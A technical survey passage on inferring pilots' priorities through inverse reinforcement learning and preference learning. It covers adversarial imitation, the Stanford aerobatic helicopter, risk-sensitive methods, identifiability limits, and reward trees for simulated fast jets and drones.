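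Adversarial methods use two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The policy flies the aircraft in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the pilot's. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies the policy's flying as the pilot's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) produces only a policy, while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also recovers a reward function.

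GAIL can work with fairly little human data. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports that it learned to land a simulated drone from 100 human landings, about 30 minutes of flying. It passed the average human score after 100 rounds of training and reached the top of the human range after 400. However, the finished policy does not show how the pilots weighed speed against a soft touchdown.

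### The aerobatic helicopter

The best-known flights in this field were made by Stanford University's model helicopters. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a competition helicopter about 1.4 m long to perform flips, rolls and "funnels", which are fast circles flown sideways with the nose or tail pointing at the centre.

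Their reward function had 24 features, including squared errors in position and speed, the size of the control inputs, and how much the inputs changed from one moment to the next. The balance between these features was critical to flying well. The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to find the weights, but its intermediate weights often produced policies that were unsafe to fly. This weakness is inherent in the loop, because each wrong guess at the weights leads to a policy optimized for the wrong reward, and comparing that policy with the pilot on a real helicopter requires flying it.

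The team therefore kept the idea of the algorithm but adjusted the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in the simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

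The helicopter flew 12 circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 m. Expert pilots could keep this up for one or two circuits at most. The researchers had learned from the pilot's flying what to fix, but they chose the final weights themselves.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, instead inferred the path the pilot had been trying to fly. The pilot demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers typically kept about five good attempts. A simple average would not have worked because the pilot's timing within the manoeuvre varied slightly between attempts, and the average of several flyable paths may be one that no helicopter can fly.

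The researchers instead treated every attempt as an imperfect copy of one hidden path, stretched or squeezed in time. Their algorithm alternated between lining up the attempts and improving its estimate of the path, which had to be consistent with a model of how the helicopter moves. The researchers could also add what the pilot knew about the manoeuvre, for instance that the helicopter should not drift during a flip on the spot. The reward function then penalised deviations from the inferred path.

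With this method, the team could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and the helicopter flew as well as their expert pilot and often better.

Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked once they had a good path. That was convenient for aerobatics, but it makes the helicopter's success weak evidence that anyone can recover a pilot's weights. The method also depends on all the attempts having the same aim. If half of the recorded pilots divert and half continue, there is no single intended path to find.

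### Experiments with a known answer

Nobody can look up a pilot's true weights, so an inferred reward function is hard to check. Some researchers have avoided this problem by studying tasks where they knew the aim in advance.

Takase, in *Learning Flight Control Skills by Imitating Expert Demonstrations*, recorded ten human demonstrations in a flight simulator that did not move. The task was to lower the nose of a large transport aircraft from 7.68 to 5 degrees in turbulence, using only the elevator. Takase then trained policies with GAIL and AIRL. Both performed about as well as the human when given only the target angle, the current angle and the rate of change, but did badly when given all nine available measurements. With GAIL, the elevator command stayed close to the human's average.

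AIRL also produced a reward function, which Takase displayed as a heat map. The reward was highest at an angle of about 5 to 6 degrees with the nose steady or dropping slowly. This matches the instruction to hold 5 degrees, so the method recovered the aim of the task, which was already known. The heat map doesn't show how the pilot weighed accuracy against smooth control.

Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023), in *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, had numerical weights to check against. They want to build an assistant that suggests flight paths to suit a drone pilot's skill and preferences. In their experiment, the "pilot" was a computer program that steered a real quadcopter to a fixed point by minimising

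*J* = ∫ (*X*ᵀ*QX* + *U*ᵀ*RU*) d*t*

Here *X* is the quadcopter's state, *U* is the pilot's command, the matrix *Q* weights position and heading errors, and the matrix *R* weights large commands. The commands that minimise such a cost are a fixed linear function of the state. The researchers knew *Q* and *R* because they had chosen them.

Town and colleagues flew the quadcopter 13 times for 200 seconds each, from random starting points. Small artificial disturbances to the commands kept it moving enough to produce informative data. The algorithm recovered the program's control law almost perfectly, with an average error of about 0.00000003. But the weights it found differed substantially from the true ones and varied from flight to flight, depending on the algorithm's random starting guess. The researchers expected this, since many sets of weights lead to the same control law in this problem.

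Ordinary regression could have found the control law too, because the recorded commands were an exact linear function of the state. Inverse reinforcement learning was used to find the weights, but it did not recover them even from an ideal pilot who followed the assumed model perfectly. Human pilots are less consistent and may not follow the model at all. The researchers say they still need to test the method with human pilots.

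A pilot's inputs also reveal less about the weights while a control is at its limit, because a pilot who wants slightly more makes the same input as one who wants much more. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) examines simulated pitch control in which the control sometimes reaches its limit. Tightening that limit from 0.11 to 0.07 increased the time the control spent there from 19 time steps to 40.

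Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, tested whether inferred rewards could reveal a broader plan. Their data came from 36 simulated engagements between computer-controlled ground squads in a combat game, with no aircraft or human decisions. One side always attacked directly. The researchers set the other side to attack directly in 12 engagements, go around the side in 13 and fall back in 11.

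The computer recorded every player's position and health every three seconds. The researchers inferred a reward function for each engagement from features such as the distance to the nearest player on each side. They then trained a classifier to identify the strategy, each time training it on 35 engagements and testing it on the one left out. It was right 72% of the time using the inferred rewards and 61% using a summary of the behaviour. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right 36% of the time.

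The inferred rewards were clearly informative, but they outperformed the behaviour summary by only about four engagements out of 36. The method also worked poorly when the squads started close together, because the players died before they could carry out a plan. A short emergency in an aircraft might reveal just as little about the crew's priorities.

### Attitudes to rare bad outcomes

The methods described so far assume that a pilot cares only about averages. Suppose two safe routes differ only in how predictable their fuel burn is. The steady route always uses 1,200 kg. The shortcut uses 1,100 kg nine times in ten, but one time in ten it is closed and the aircraft burns 2,100 kg, so its average is also 1,200 kg.

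| Route | Average burn | Average burn in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,200 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Shortcut | 1,200 kg | 2,100 kg |

Many captains would surely prefer the steady route. A reward function that subtracts one point per kilogram gives the two routes the same average score, so it can't explain this preference. A risk-sensitive version adds a number, λ, for how much the pilot dwells on bad outcomes:

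cost = (1 − λ) × average burn + λ × average burn in the worst tenth of cases

A pilot with λ = 0 cares only about the average, and one with λ = 1 only about the worst tenth. The steady route costs 1,200 for every pilot, while the shortcut costs 1,200 + 900λ. Any pilot with λ above zero therefore takes the steady route.

To measure λ, the researcher has to increase the steady route's fuel burn. If the pilot still prefers that route when it burns 1,300 kg, λ must be at least 0.11. If the pilot chooses the shortcut when the steady route burns 1,500 kg, λ is at most 0.33.

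Majumdar, Singh, Pavone and a colleague introduced a method of this kind in 2017, based on "coherent" risk models. These are scoring rules that meet a few consistency conditions, such as never giving the better score to a route that is worse in every possible outcome. The rule with λ is one of them. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) continues this work with methods that assume less about the rule's form. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds active learning, in which a program selects the most informative cases to put to the expert. In the example, it might next ask about a steady route that burns 1,400 kg.

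*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also allows for prospect theory, so it could represent the captain who sees a diversion as the loss of a planned arrival. The method infers the model's parameters from a person's behaviour, assuming the person decides as the model describes.

A pilot's attitude to risk matters a great deal in aviation, where the worst outcomes are rare and terrible, but it is especially hard to infer from choices involving those outcomes. When the only bad outcome is the loss of the aircraft, a pilot who gives extra weight to rare disasters may take the same detours as one who values the aircraft more. To tell them apart, a researcher would need choices among several kinds of gamble, and ordinary flights rarely supply them.

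### The missing study of real pilots

For a survey presented in January 2025 and later revised, Nigam and colleagues searched a large database for papers containing the phrase "inverse reinforcement learning". They found more than 3,000 in engineering but just over 100 in aerospace. The aerospace count includes work on spacecraft, and the engineering count leaves out computer science, where most of the basic research appears. Some of the gap exists because aerospace is only one branch of engineering, so it would be fairer to divide each count by the total number of papers in the field.

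The survey offers several reasons for the gap:

- Aviation software needs extensive testing, and there are few theoretical guarantees for policies trained on inferred rewards.
- Airlines and authorities restrict access to flight data, especially detailed records of emergencies.
- Researchers have no standard test problems on which to compare their methods.
- Busy airspace contains many aircraft and people whose decisions affect one another.
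- Regulators take a long time to approve new technology.
- An aircraft's systems depend on one another and on outside information such as weather and air traffic control.

The shortage of data is probably the main reason for the lack of work on judgement. Regulation can delay a product, but it doesn't stop a university from analysing recorded flights.

None of the 24 papers that the survey describes in detail appears to have recovered the weights that real pilots give to fuel, risk or survivability. Many of the papers trained a policy without inferring a reward function. A brief search beyond the survey also found no such study, but it was too limited to establish that none exists.

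Some studies come close to inferring how pilots weigh danger. Tolstaya and colleagues used real landings but inferred controllers' safety criteria rather than pilots'. According to the survey, one team used real flights between Barcelona and Madrid, with weather data, to predict aircraft paths. Another compared normal landings at Dallas Fort Worth with abandoned ones to find early signs that a crew would break off the approach. Both teams used inverse reinforcement learning for prediction, and the survey doesn't report a weight that pilots give to danger.

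In *Application of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve Autonomy*, Brown (2023) used a computer to plan routes for an unmanned radar aircraft searching the sea. It looked for routes that burnt little fuel, were likely to detect ships and returned to each area often. It produced a range of routes that balanced these aims differently, without using any pilot's choices. Brown did apply inverse reinforcement learning to human decisions, but they were a radar operator's, not a pilot's.

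The weather ratings that Driskill and colleagues collected yielded weights from real pilots, but those pilots were rating their comfort and had no fuel to trade against it. The routes that Knecht and Frazier's 30 pilots drew around bad weather would be better data, because the maps gave the odds of damage and a shorter route saved fuel. A researcher could fit a maximum-entropy model to the drawings and estimate how much extra distance each pilot would fly to avoid a given risk. The model couldn't express that trade-off in fuel alone, because the pilots were also late on the days when fuel cost twice as much. The drawings therefore don't show how much of the extra risk they took to save fuel and how much to save time.

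## Why choices do not reveal their reasons

The expert's detour burns 400 kg more fuel than the direct route and cuts the chance of losing the aircraft from 2.0% to 0.5%. Suppose the pilot cares only about fuel and danger, and let *w* be the number of kilograms the pilot would burn to remove one percentage point of risk. The pilot takes the detour if

*w* × (risk on direct route − risk on detour) > 400

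The difference in risk is 1.5 points, so the choice shows that *w* is more than about 267 kg but sets no upper limit. A pilot with a *w* of 300 kg and one with a *w* of 30,000 kg would both have turned.

Even the lower limit depends on what the pilot believed. The 2.0% figure is the engineer's, and the pilot may have had a different one in mind.

| Pilot's estimate of risk on direct route | Estimated reduction from detour | What the detour shows about *w* |
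|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.5 points | more than 800 kg |
| 2.0% | 1.5 points | more than 267 kg |
| 4.5% | 4.0 points | more than 100 kg |

A bold pilot with a *w* of 150 who thinks the direct route carries a 4.5% risk can take the same detour as a careful pilot with a *w* of 300 who correctly puts the risk at 2%. With an accurate forecast, the bold pilot would fly direct and the careful one would still take the detour. An engineer who assumed that both pilots knew the true risk when they chose the detour would overestimate the bold pilot's *w* by more than three quarters.

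Data from more flights don't necessarily reveal a pilot's reasons. A pilot who believes every risk is three times its true size and has a *w* of 100 makes exactly the same choices as one who judges every risk correctly and has a *w* of 300. The choices depend only on *w* multiplied by the believed risk, so the two pilots can't be told apart by their choices.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and machine-learning researchers handle this problem. For a task with ten states and two actions, they count ten free numbers in the policy, but 211 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and attitude to delay behind it. Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption to make about pilots' beliefs about rare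 accidents, since most pilots never get the feedback that would correct a wrong estimate.

Researchers who know the reward can also infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants only to win the game. They then worked out from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances. A pilot's reward is harder to specify. Researchers can instead tell pilots the odds, as Knecht and Frazier did on their maps, but this works only if the pilots use the numbers.

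### Many reward functions, one set of flights

Even if the engineer knows exactly what the pilot believed, many reward functions will still fit the pilot's behaviour. Researchers call this problem partial identifiability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that it comes from the model rather than from any one method, so a better algorithm won't remove it.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example. Under the maximum-entropy model, an engineer can always get a perfect fit by scoring each action with the natural logarithm of the fraction of the time the pilot chooses it. If a pilot takes the detour nine times in ten, the detour scores −0.11 and the direct route −2.30. These scores reproduce the pilot's choices, but they don't account for fuel or danger, so they can't predict what the pilot will do when either changes.

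Other ambiguities are milder, and the simplest is an added constant. If an engineer adds *c* points to the reward at every step, and every flight has *T* steps, every total rises by *cT* and the ranking of flights stays the same. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) treats this ambiguity as harmless because its tasks never end, so a constant can't favour one policy over another. But real flights end, and some last longer than others, so an extra point per minute would give a detour that adds 20 minutes to the flight an extra 20 points.

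Rescaling is harmless too, as long as the engineer rescales everything. If the engineer doubles the penalties for fuel and loss and then adds a fixed penalty of 500 points for arriving late, lateness counts for half as much relative to fuel and loss as it would have without the doubling.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′ as follows:

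new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the extra terms over a whole flight are

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_{T−1})] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If all the flights share the same start and finish, they all receive the same total bonus, so the best route does not change.

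For example, suppose the potential rises by one point for every kilometre closer to the destination. On a 600 km trip, every route that arrives earns 600 extra points, however indirect it is. Recordings of flights that reached the destination therefore can't show whether the pilot values getting closer to it. This matters when the pilot can turn back, because a flight that returns to its departure airport earns none of those points. In the standard mathematical model, where γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the final term shrinks to zero, so shaping does not change which choices are best, wherever the aircraft goes.

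### When the storm changes

A more dangerous ambiguity is about what the pilot dislikes. For example, two reward functions might each subtract one point per kilogram of fuel. The "loss" version also subtracts 30,000 points if the aircraft is lost. The "route" version instead subtracts 600 points for flying direct or 150 for the detour, whether or not the aircraft is lost.

| Storm | Reward function | Direct | Detour | Best route |
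|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2.0% risk on direct route | Loss | −1,600 | −1,550 | Detour |
| Original, 2.0% risk on direct route | Route | −1,600 | −1,550 | Detour |
| Weaker, 0.6% risk on direct route | Loss | −1,180 | −1,550 | Direct |
| Weaker, 0.6% risk on direct route | Route | −1,600 | −1,550 | Detour |

The average scores are identical in the original storm, so no number of flights recorded there could distinguish the two versions, but they recommend different routes in the weaker storm.

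In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the term S′-redistribution for moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. They proved that, because of it, there is no general guarantee that a reward function that fits the old behaviour will still be accurate when the odds of those outcomes change. Some of these reward functions will be as wrong in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows, even if the odds change only slightly and in only one state.

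How much the recordings reveal also depends on how consistently the pilot chooses. Skalse and Abate show that if a pilot always takes the best action, the recordings reveal which action is best but usually not how the others rank. For example, if a pilot always takes the detour, the recordings don't show whether it is better to fly direct or turn back when air traffic control closes the detour. A pilot who sometimes picks other options, and picks the better ones more often, reveals the whole ranking in that environment. Neither kind of pilot helps with states that nobody visits, such as landing below the required fuel reserve. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that changing the reward in those states doesn't affect how well it fits the recordings.

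The engineer can rule out the "route" version by assuming that only fuel and loss count. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the permitted reward functions can avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true one is among those permitted. This assumption would exclude the true reward function of a pilot who avoids the direct route because turbulence makes passengers sick, since that pilot really does dislike the route itself.

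The adversarial method AIRL builds in a restriction of this kind. It splits its score into a reward and a shaping term, which is meant to capture whatever is specific to the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged "ant". When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy trained by GAIL, which learns no separate reward, failed completely, but the ant learned to crawl with the reward from AIRL. AIRL's mathematical guarantee requires that each action have a predictable outcome and that the reward depend only on the state. The storm meets neither condition, because loss depends on chance and fuel burn depends on what the pilot does.

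### What engineers must assume about pilots

To infer a reward function from choices, engineers need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act on their preferences. Real pilots won't match the model exactly, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. Skalse and Abate worked out which kinds of misspecification the three most common models are robust to.

| Model | Assumption about the pilot | Errors that still give the right ranking of policies |
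|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes better actions more often | Wrong level of consistency |
| Maximum causal entropy | Seeks reward but also keeps choices varied | Wrong weight on variety |

The tolerable errors only rescale the inferred weights. If an engineer assumes that pilots are twice as consistent as they are, all the weights come out half as large, and the trade-off between fuel and danger stays the same. More errors are tolerable if the engineer needs only the best policy and not the full ranking. The Boltzmann model then works for any pilot who takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally.

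A wrong discount factor does more harm. Suppose a pilot is equally willing to burn 400 kg of fuel now or accept 1.5 points of risk from a storm an hour away, and does not discount future risk. The true *w* is 267. If the engineer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the storm's risk counts for only 55% as much, and the engineer infers a *w* of about 487. A planner that used this weight with the same discount factor would handle the distant storm correctly because the two errors cancel. But it would burn up to 661 kg to avoid an identical storm ten minutes away, while the pilot would burn at most 400 kg.

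A transition model describes what follows each action, and a wrong one causes similar problems. An engineer makes this mistake by using the true risk of 2% when the pilot believed it was 4.5%.

Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition model can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. This is the worst case over every conceivable reward function. In the example with one weight, a discount factor of 0.999 gives a *w* of 283, which is a tolerable error. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, and better models to smaller ones. So improving the model is worthwhile, but a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, especially when the reward is represented by a large neural network, which allows almost any formula.

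### Rules, poor information, habits and mistakes

Rules are probably the easiest thing to mistake for a preference. Suppose an airline tells its crews to stay at least 20 nautical miles from storms, and one crew burns an extra 900 kg of fuel to comply, which cuts the risk by half a point. An engineer who doesn't know about the rule will infer that the crew would burn more than 1,800 kg to avoid one point of risk. A planner that used the same weight for icing, where the airline has no such rule, would burn far more fuel than the crew would choose to.

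An order can distort the weight in the other direction. If a commander tells a military transport crew to arrive by noon, and only the direct route is fast enough, choosing that route looks like indifference to danger. The same crew might take the detour the next day with no deadline, and a program with no record of the order would treat the difference as inconsistency.

Engineers can look for signs of a rule in how pilots' choices change. A preference should give way gradually as the detour gets longer, whereas a rule should hold up to its limit and then stop abruptly. The test isn't conclusive, because many pilots also have personal minimums, which look just as abrupt. It is better to keep the rules and orders in the data. Amin and colleagues' model can include them because it splits the reward into lasting priorities, which the program must learn, and a goal for the particular task, which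 the program is given.

Poor information is just as easy to mistake for caution. Suppose the direct route carries a 3.5% risk on half of all days and 0.5% on the rest, while the detour always carries 0.5% and burns an extra 400 kg of fuel. Two pilots would each burn up to 300 kg to avoid one percentage point of risk. The pilot with a working weather radar takes the detour only on the bad days. The pilot without one knows only that the direct route's average risk is 2%. This pilot would burn up to 450 kg to avoid the extra 1.5 points and therefore takes the detour every day, twice as often as the other pilot, despite having the same priorities.

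A program with full weather records would struggle to explain those extra detours. On good days, the pilot without radar burnt 400 kg of fuel on a detour that made the flight no safer. No weight on losing the aircraft, however large, can justify that choice, so the program would have to treat the detours as noise or wrongly infer that the pilot likes them. To avoid this, engineers need to record what the pilot could see at the time, and not add better weather data afterwards as if the pilot had known it.

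Habits create a similar problem. A pilot who trained beside mountains may always pass storms on the left, away from the high ground, and keep doing so over flat country. If the recordings come mostly from flat country, a program could infer that the pilot values turning left. Making the left turn use more fuel may expose the habit, but a pilot who still turns left when it burns an extra 300 kg could have a strong reason or could have not considered turning right. The second case will be common if Klein is correct that experts usually act on the first workable option.

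Mistakes are the most worrying case. A behavioural model can allow for random slips as noise, but a mistake that many pilots make in the same direction looks like a goal. If crews tend to press on with a poor approach because the runway is close, a program built on the assumption that they choose well will overestimate how much they value landing on the first attempt. A system trained by reinforcement learning will then pursue that goal more consistently than the crews did, whereas a clone would press on only about as often as they do.

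Skalse and Abate report that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program can't learn pilots' biases and priorities together from their behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. Some useless explanations always fit, such as that the pilot never makes mistakes and wanted only to do exactly what the recording shows. Someone has to supply outside knowledge, for instance that no crew wants to run off the end of a runway.

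### Watching pilots in different situations

Collecting more varied demonstrations could help. The "loss" and "route" reward functions predict the same choice in the original storm, but observing the pilot once in the weaker storm would distinguish them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that, under the standard model of noisy choice, observing someone's choices in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The environments have to differ in the right ways, and if data are limited, a small difference between them may leave a large error in the estimated reward.

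Amin and colleagues use a binary search to show how quickly this can work if the learner chooses the tasks. Suppose an engineer knows that *w* lies between 0 and 1,600 kg, and offers the pilot a simulated detour that burns an extra 800 kg of fuel and removes one point of risk. If the pilot accepts, *w* is at least 800 kg, and the next detour burns an extra 1,200 kg. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices reduce it to less than 2 kg. In their proof, the search runs on every state at once, so it doesn't need more demonstrations as the number of states grows.

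The proof assumes a pilot who always chooses the best option. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of ten correct answers would be only 35%, and a single wrong answer would permanently exclude the true weight from the search. Engineers could repeat questions or use a model that allows for noise, but this would take more of the pilot's time. They would also have to make sure the pilot believed the stated odds. Otherwise the search would give a very precise value for the weight multiplied by the pilot's exaggeration of the odds.

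In ordinary operations, the weather and the schedule choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues' program then proposes a plan for each task, and a person corrects any plan that falls too far short. They proved that the number of corrections has a limit, proportional to

*d*² log(*d*/ε)

where *d* is the number of unknown weights and ε is the largest shortfall the person will accept. Going from two weights to the 24 in the Stanford helicopter's first reward function raises *d*² from 4 to 576.

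The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. A program could propose acceptable plans for years of similar flights, learn almost nothing from them, and then propose a bad one for the first unusual storm. This is tolerable if a person reviews each plan before take-off and can recognise a bad one, but much less so if the program has to decide alone in the air.

Both results also require the pilot's priorities to stay the same from task to task. If a pilot accepts more risk when late, the engineer has to record the lateness and treat it as part of the task. Otherwise, one pilot's flights will seem to come from several pilots.

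### Keeping several answers

An engineer can also keep every weight that fits the recordings. Suppose they fit any *w* between 267 and 2,000 kg per point of risk, and a new detour burns an extra 800 kg of fuel but removes one point of risk. At the low end, taking the detour wastes 533 kg. At the high end, flying direct is a mistake equivalent to 1,200 kg. A planner designed to minimize its worst possible mistake will therefore take the detour.

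This needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. The expert's single detour showed only that *w* was more than 267, and without an upper limit on *w*, there is no limit to how bad a mistake flying direct could be. A cautious planner would then accept any detour the tanks allowed, and would rank staying on the ground above flying at all. To find an upper limit, engineers need examples of pilots turning down a safer route because it cost too much, and an airline may be reluctant to publicise those.

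The range of candidate reward functions also has to include the correct one. If every candidate leaves out the fuel reserve, they can all give a high score to a detour that lands the aircraft with too little fuel. Agreement among candidates is reassuring only for the factors they include. Disagreement is more useful, since the planner can use it to decide when to ask a person, if there is time.

Sometimes the ambiguity makes no difference. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. If the detour around the weaker storm above had needed only 20 kg of extra fuel, it would have been the better choice under both the "loss" and the "route" versions. An engineer can check for this before relying on a plan, without first working out the pilot's reasons.

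### If the behaviour is good, do the reasons matter?

Many engineers would say they don't need the pilot's reasons, only a reward function that makes the aircraft fly well. Skalse and Abate's results support this as long as the behavioural model is right and the environment doesn't change, because every reward function that fits a noisy pilot then ranks all policies the same way.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fits this description. Google Maps used 110 million trips and a model with 360 million parameters to infer what travellers value in a route, and improved its measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Whether drivers avoided a certain hill because of fuel, the view or habit didn't matter, because the hill did not change.

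But engineers hardly need inverse reinforcement learning when the task stays the same, because, as Amin and colleagues note, a program can simply copy the first demonstration. Engineers infer a pilot's weights mainly because the weights might carry over to a storm no pilot has faced, and that is where the ambiguity starts to matter. Rawat and Rust warn that a car with rewards learned in a city could do badly in the countryside for this reason. They also cite a study in which rewards learned from human drivers guided a car well in situations missing from its training. Transfer is more likely to work when the formula contains the things people care about and the new situation changes only their amounts.

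Engineers also have to be able to tell whether the behaviour is good. Like pilots, they can learn little about rare dangers from a run of safe arrivals. A policy that always flew the direct route would have excellent fuel figures, and its danger would not be apparent from its record until it lost an aircraft.

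## Asking pilots to compare flights and explain themselves

Flight recordings include only flights that someone chose to make, and they rarely show the reasons for the pilot's decisions. Engineers can partly fill both gaps by asking pilots which of two flights was better, or what they were thinking when they made a decision.

### Choosing the better of two flights

In preference learning, a policy flies in a simulator, and its first flights may be almost random. An expert watches two flights and says which was better. Engineers fit a reward function to many such answers, train the policy to earn more of that reward, and show the expert some of the new flights. They repeat the cycle until the flying stops improving.

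The fitting step needs an assumption about how the answers depend on the reward. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If *G*_A and *G*_B are the total rewards of flights A and B, then

*P*(expert prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*G*_A − *G*_B)/β))

The number β sets how often the expert picks the flight with the lower reward. This almost never happens when β is close to zero, but when β is very large, the expert picks almost at random.

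Suppose pilots would burn 300 kg of fuel to remove one percentage point of risk, and β is 50. The detour around the storm removes 1.5 points, which is worth 450 kg to them. The model then predicts these answers:

| Extra fuel for the detour | Detour's lead in reward | Share preferring the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 50 | 73% |
| 450 kg | 0 | 50% |
| 500 kg | −50 | 27% |

Engineers infer the weights from the shares. The first row alone isn't enough, because a lead of 100 with a β of 100 would also give 73%. The even split in the second row shows that 1.5 points of risk are worth 450 kg, whatever β is.

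This is the maximum-entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning applied to a choice between two flights. The practical difference is that the engineers pick the two flights the pilot must choose between.

People find it easier to compare two things than to score each one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) attributes this partly to memory, since a judge who gives scores has to remember a scale, and the scale tends to drift. But *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) notes that each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward function often takes thousands of comparisons.

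### A readable reward function for fast jets

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), Bewley, Lawry and Richards tried preference learning on three tasks in a simple simulation of a fast jet. Each flight lasted about 20 to 25 seconds.

- Follow: turn onto the path of another jet, which is flying straight in the opposite direction, and stay on it.
- Chase: pursue a jet that manoeuvres erratically, keeping it in view without dropping below a safe altitude.
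- Land: approach a runway safely from a random height, attitude and sideways offset.

No pilot judged these flights. The "experts" were formulas that the researchers had written, and a computer preferred whichever flight scored higher. This was the formula for the chase, in the simulator's own units:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll angle + 100 if altitude is below 50)

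Synthetic experts supply thousands of answers without taking up pilots' time and let researchers check the learned reward function against the true one. Even so, the researchers spent several hours adjusting the formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable.

The learning program received 30 features for each second of flight, such as distance, closing speed, roll angle and g-force, and had to learn which ones mattered. A neural network can do this, but people can't easily read the result. Bewley and colleagues therefore used a reward tree, a method Bewley and Lecue had introduced earlier. It works like the decision trees in *Learning to Fly*, except that each path through the questions ends in a "leaf" that holds a reward instead of an action for that second of flight.

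The program builds the tree in four steps:

1. It gives every flight a total score, so that flights that won their comparisons tend to score higher.
2. It gives each leaf the average score per second of the flights that passed through it, weighted by how long each flight spent there.
3. It grows the tree by adding whichever question leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It stops when no single question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
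4. It prunes the tree by removing questions one at a time, then keeps the version with the best balance between accuracy and size.

For the second step, suppose two 20-second flights have total scores of −10 and −40, which is −0.5 and −2 per second. The first flight spent two seconds below the safe altitude and the second spent six. The leaf for low flying then gets a reward of (2 × −0.5 + 6 × −2)/8, or about −1.6.

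The program rebuilt the tree after every new flight. The researchers did ten runs for each task, each with 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons. They measured how much worse the jet flew with the learned reward than with the expert's own formula. A score of 0 means it flew as well as with the formula, and 1 means it flew as badly as it would at random.

| Task | Neural network (median) | Reward tree (median) |
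|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The trees did slightly worse than the networks, most noticeably on the simplest task. On the follow and land tasks, the trees predicted the experts' answers more accurately, yet the jet still flew a little worse. Engineers therefore can't choose a reward function solely by how well it predicts a judge's answers.

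In return, the researchers could inspect what the program had learned. The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves and correctly gave a low reward to flying below an altitude of 50. A jet using it broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. They traced the low reward to particular answers, including 49 comparisons in which the expert always preferred the flight that stayed above the limit.

They also found faults. The tree had no distance threshold below 43, so it could not single out the ideal distance of 20. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other jet, based on a single second in an otherwise good flight. An engineer could correct either fault by hand or collect more comparisons about it.

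Performance held up well with a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the flights, and it didn't drop much until about 20% of the answers were wrong. Learning was also fairly robust when the experts gave more weight to the end of a flight.

These results are encouraging, but the synthetic experts were easier to learn from than pilots would be, because their formulas used only features from the list of 30. A pilot may care about something that isn't on the list. Bewley and colleagues called for trials with real experts, but nobody appears to have published one for reward trees since.

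### A human judge and a real drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), by Merk, Geles and colleagues, a person judged a small drone's attempts to fly repeated powerloops, which are vertical loops. The person compared 1,064 pairs of short simulated clips and gave 1,000 usable answers, choosing "I can't tell" for the rest. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

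The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team then used human comparisons alone to teach it a vertical figure of eight. These results show that a person's comparisons can train a policy to fly difficult maneuvers, but there was only one judge, and a crash would have destroyed little of value.

### Flights that no pilot would fly
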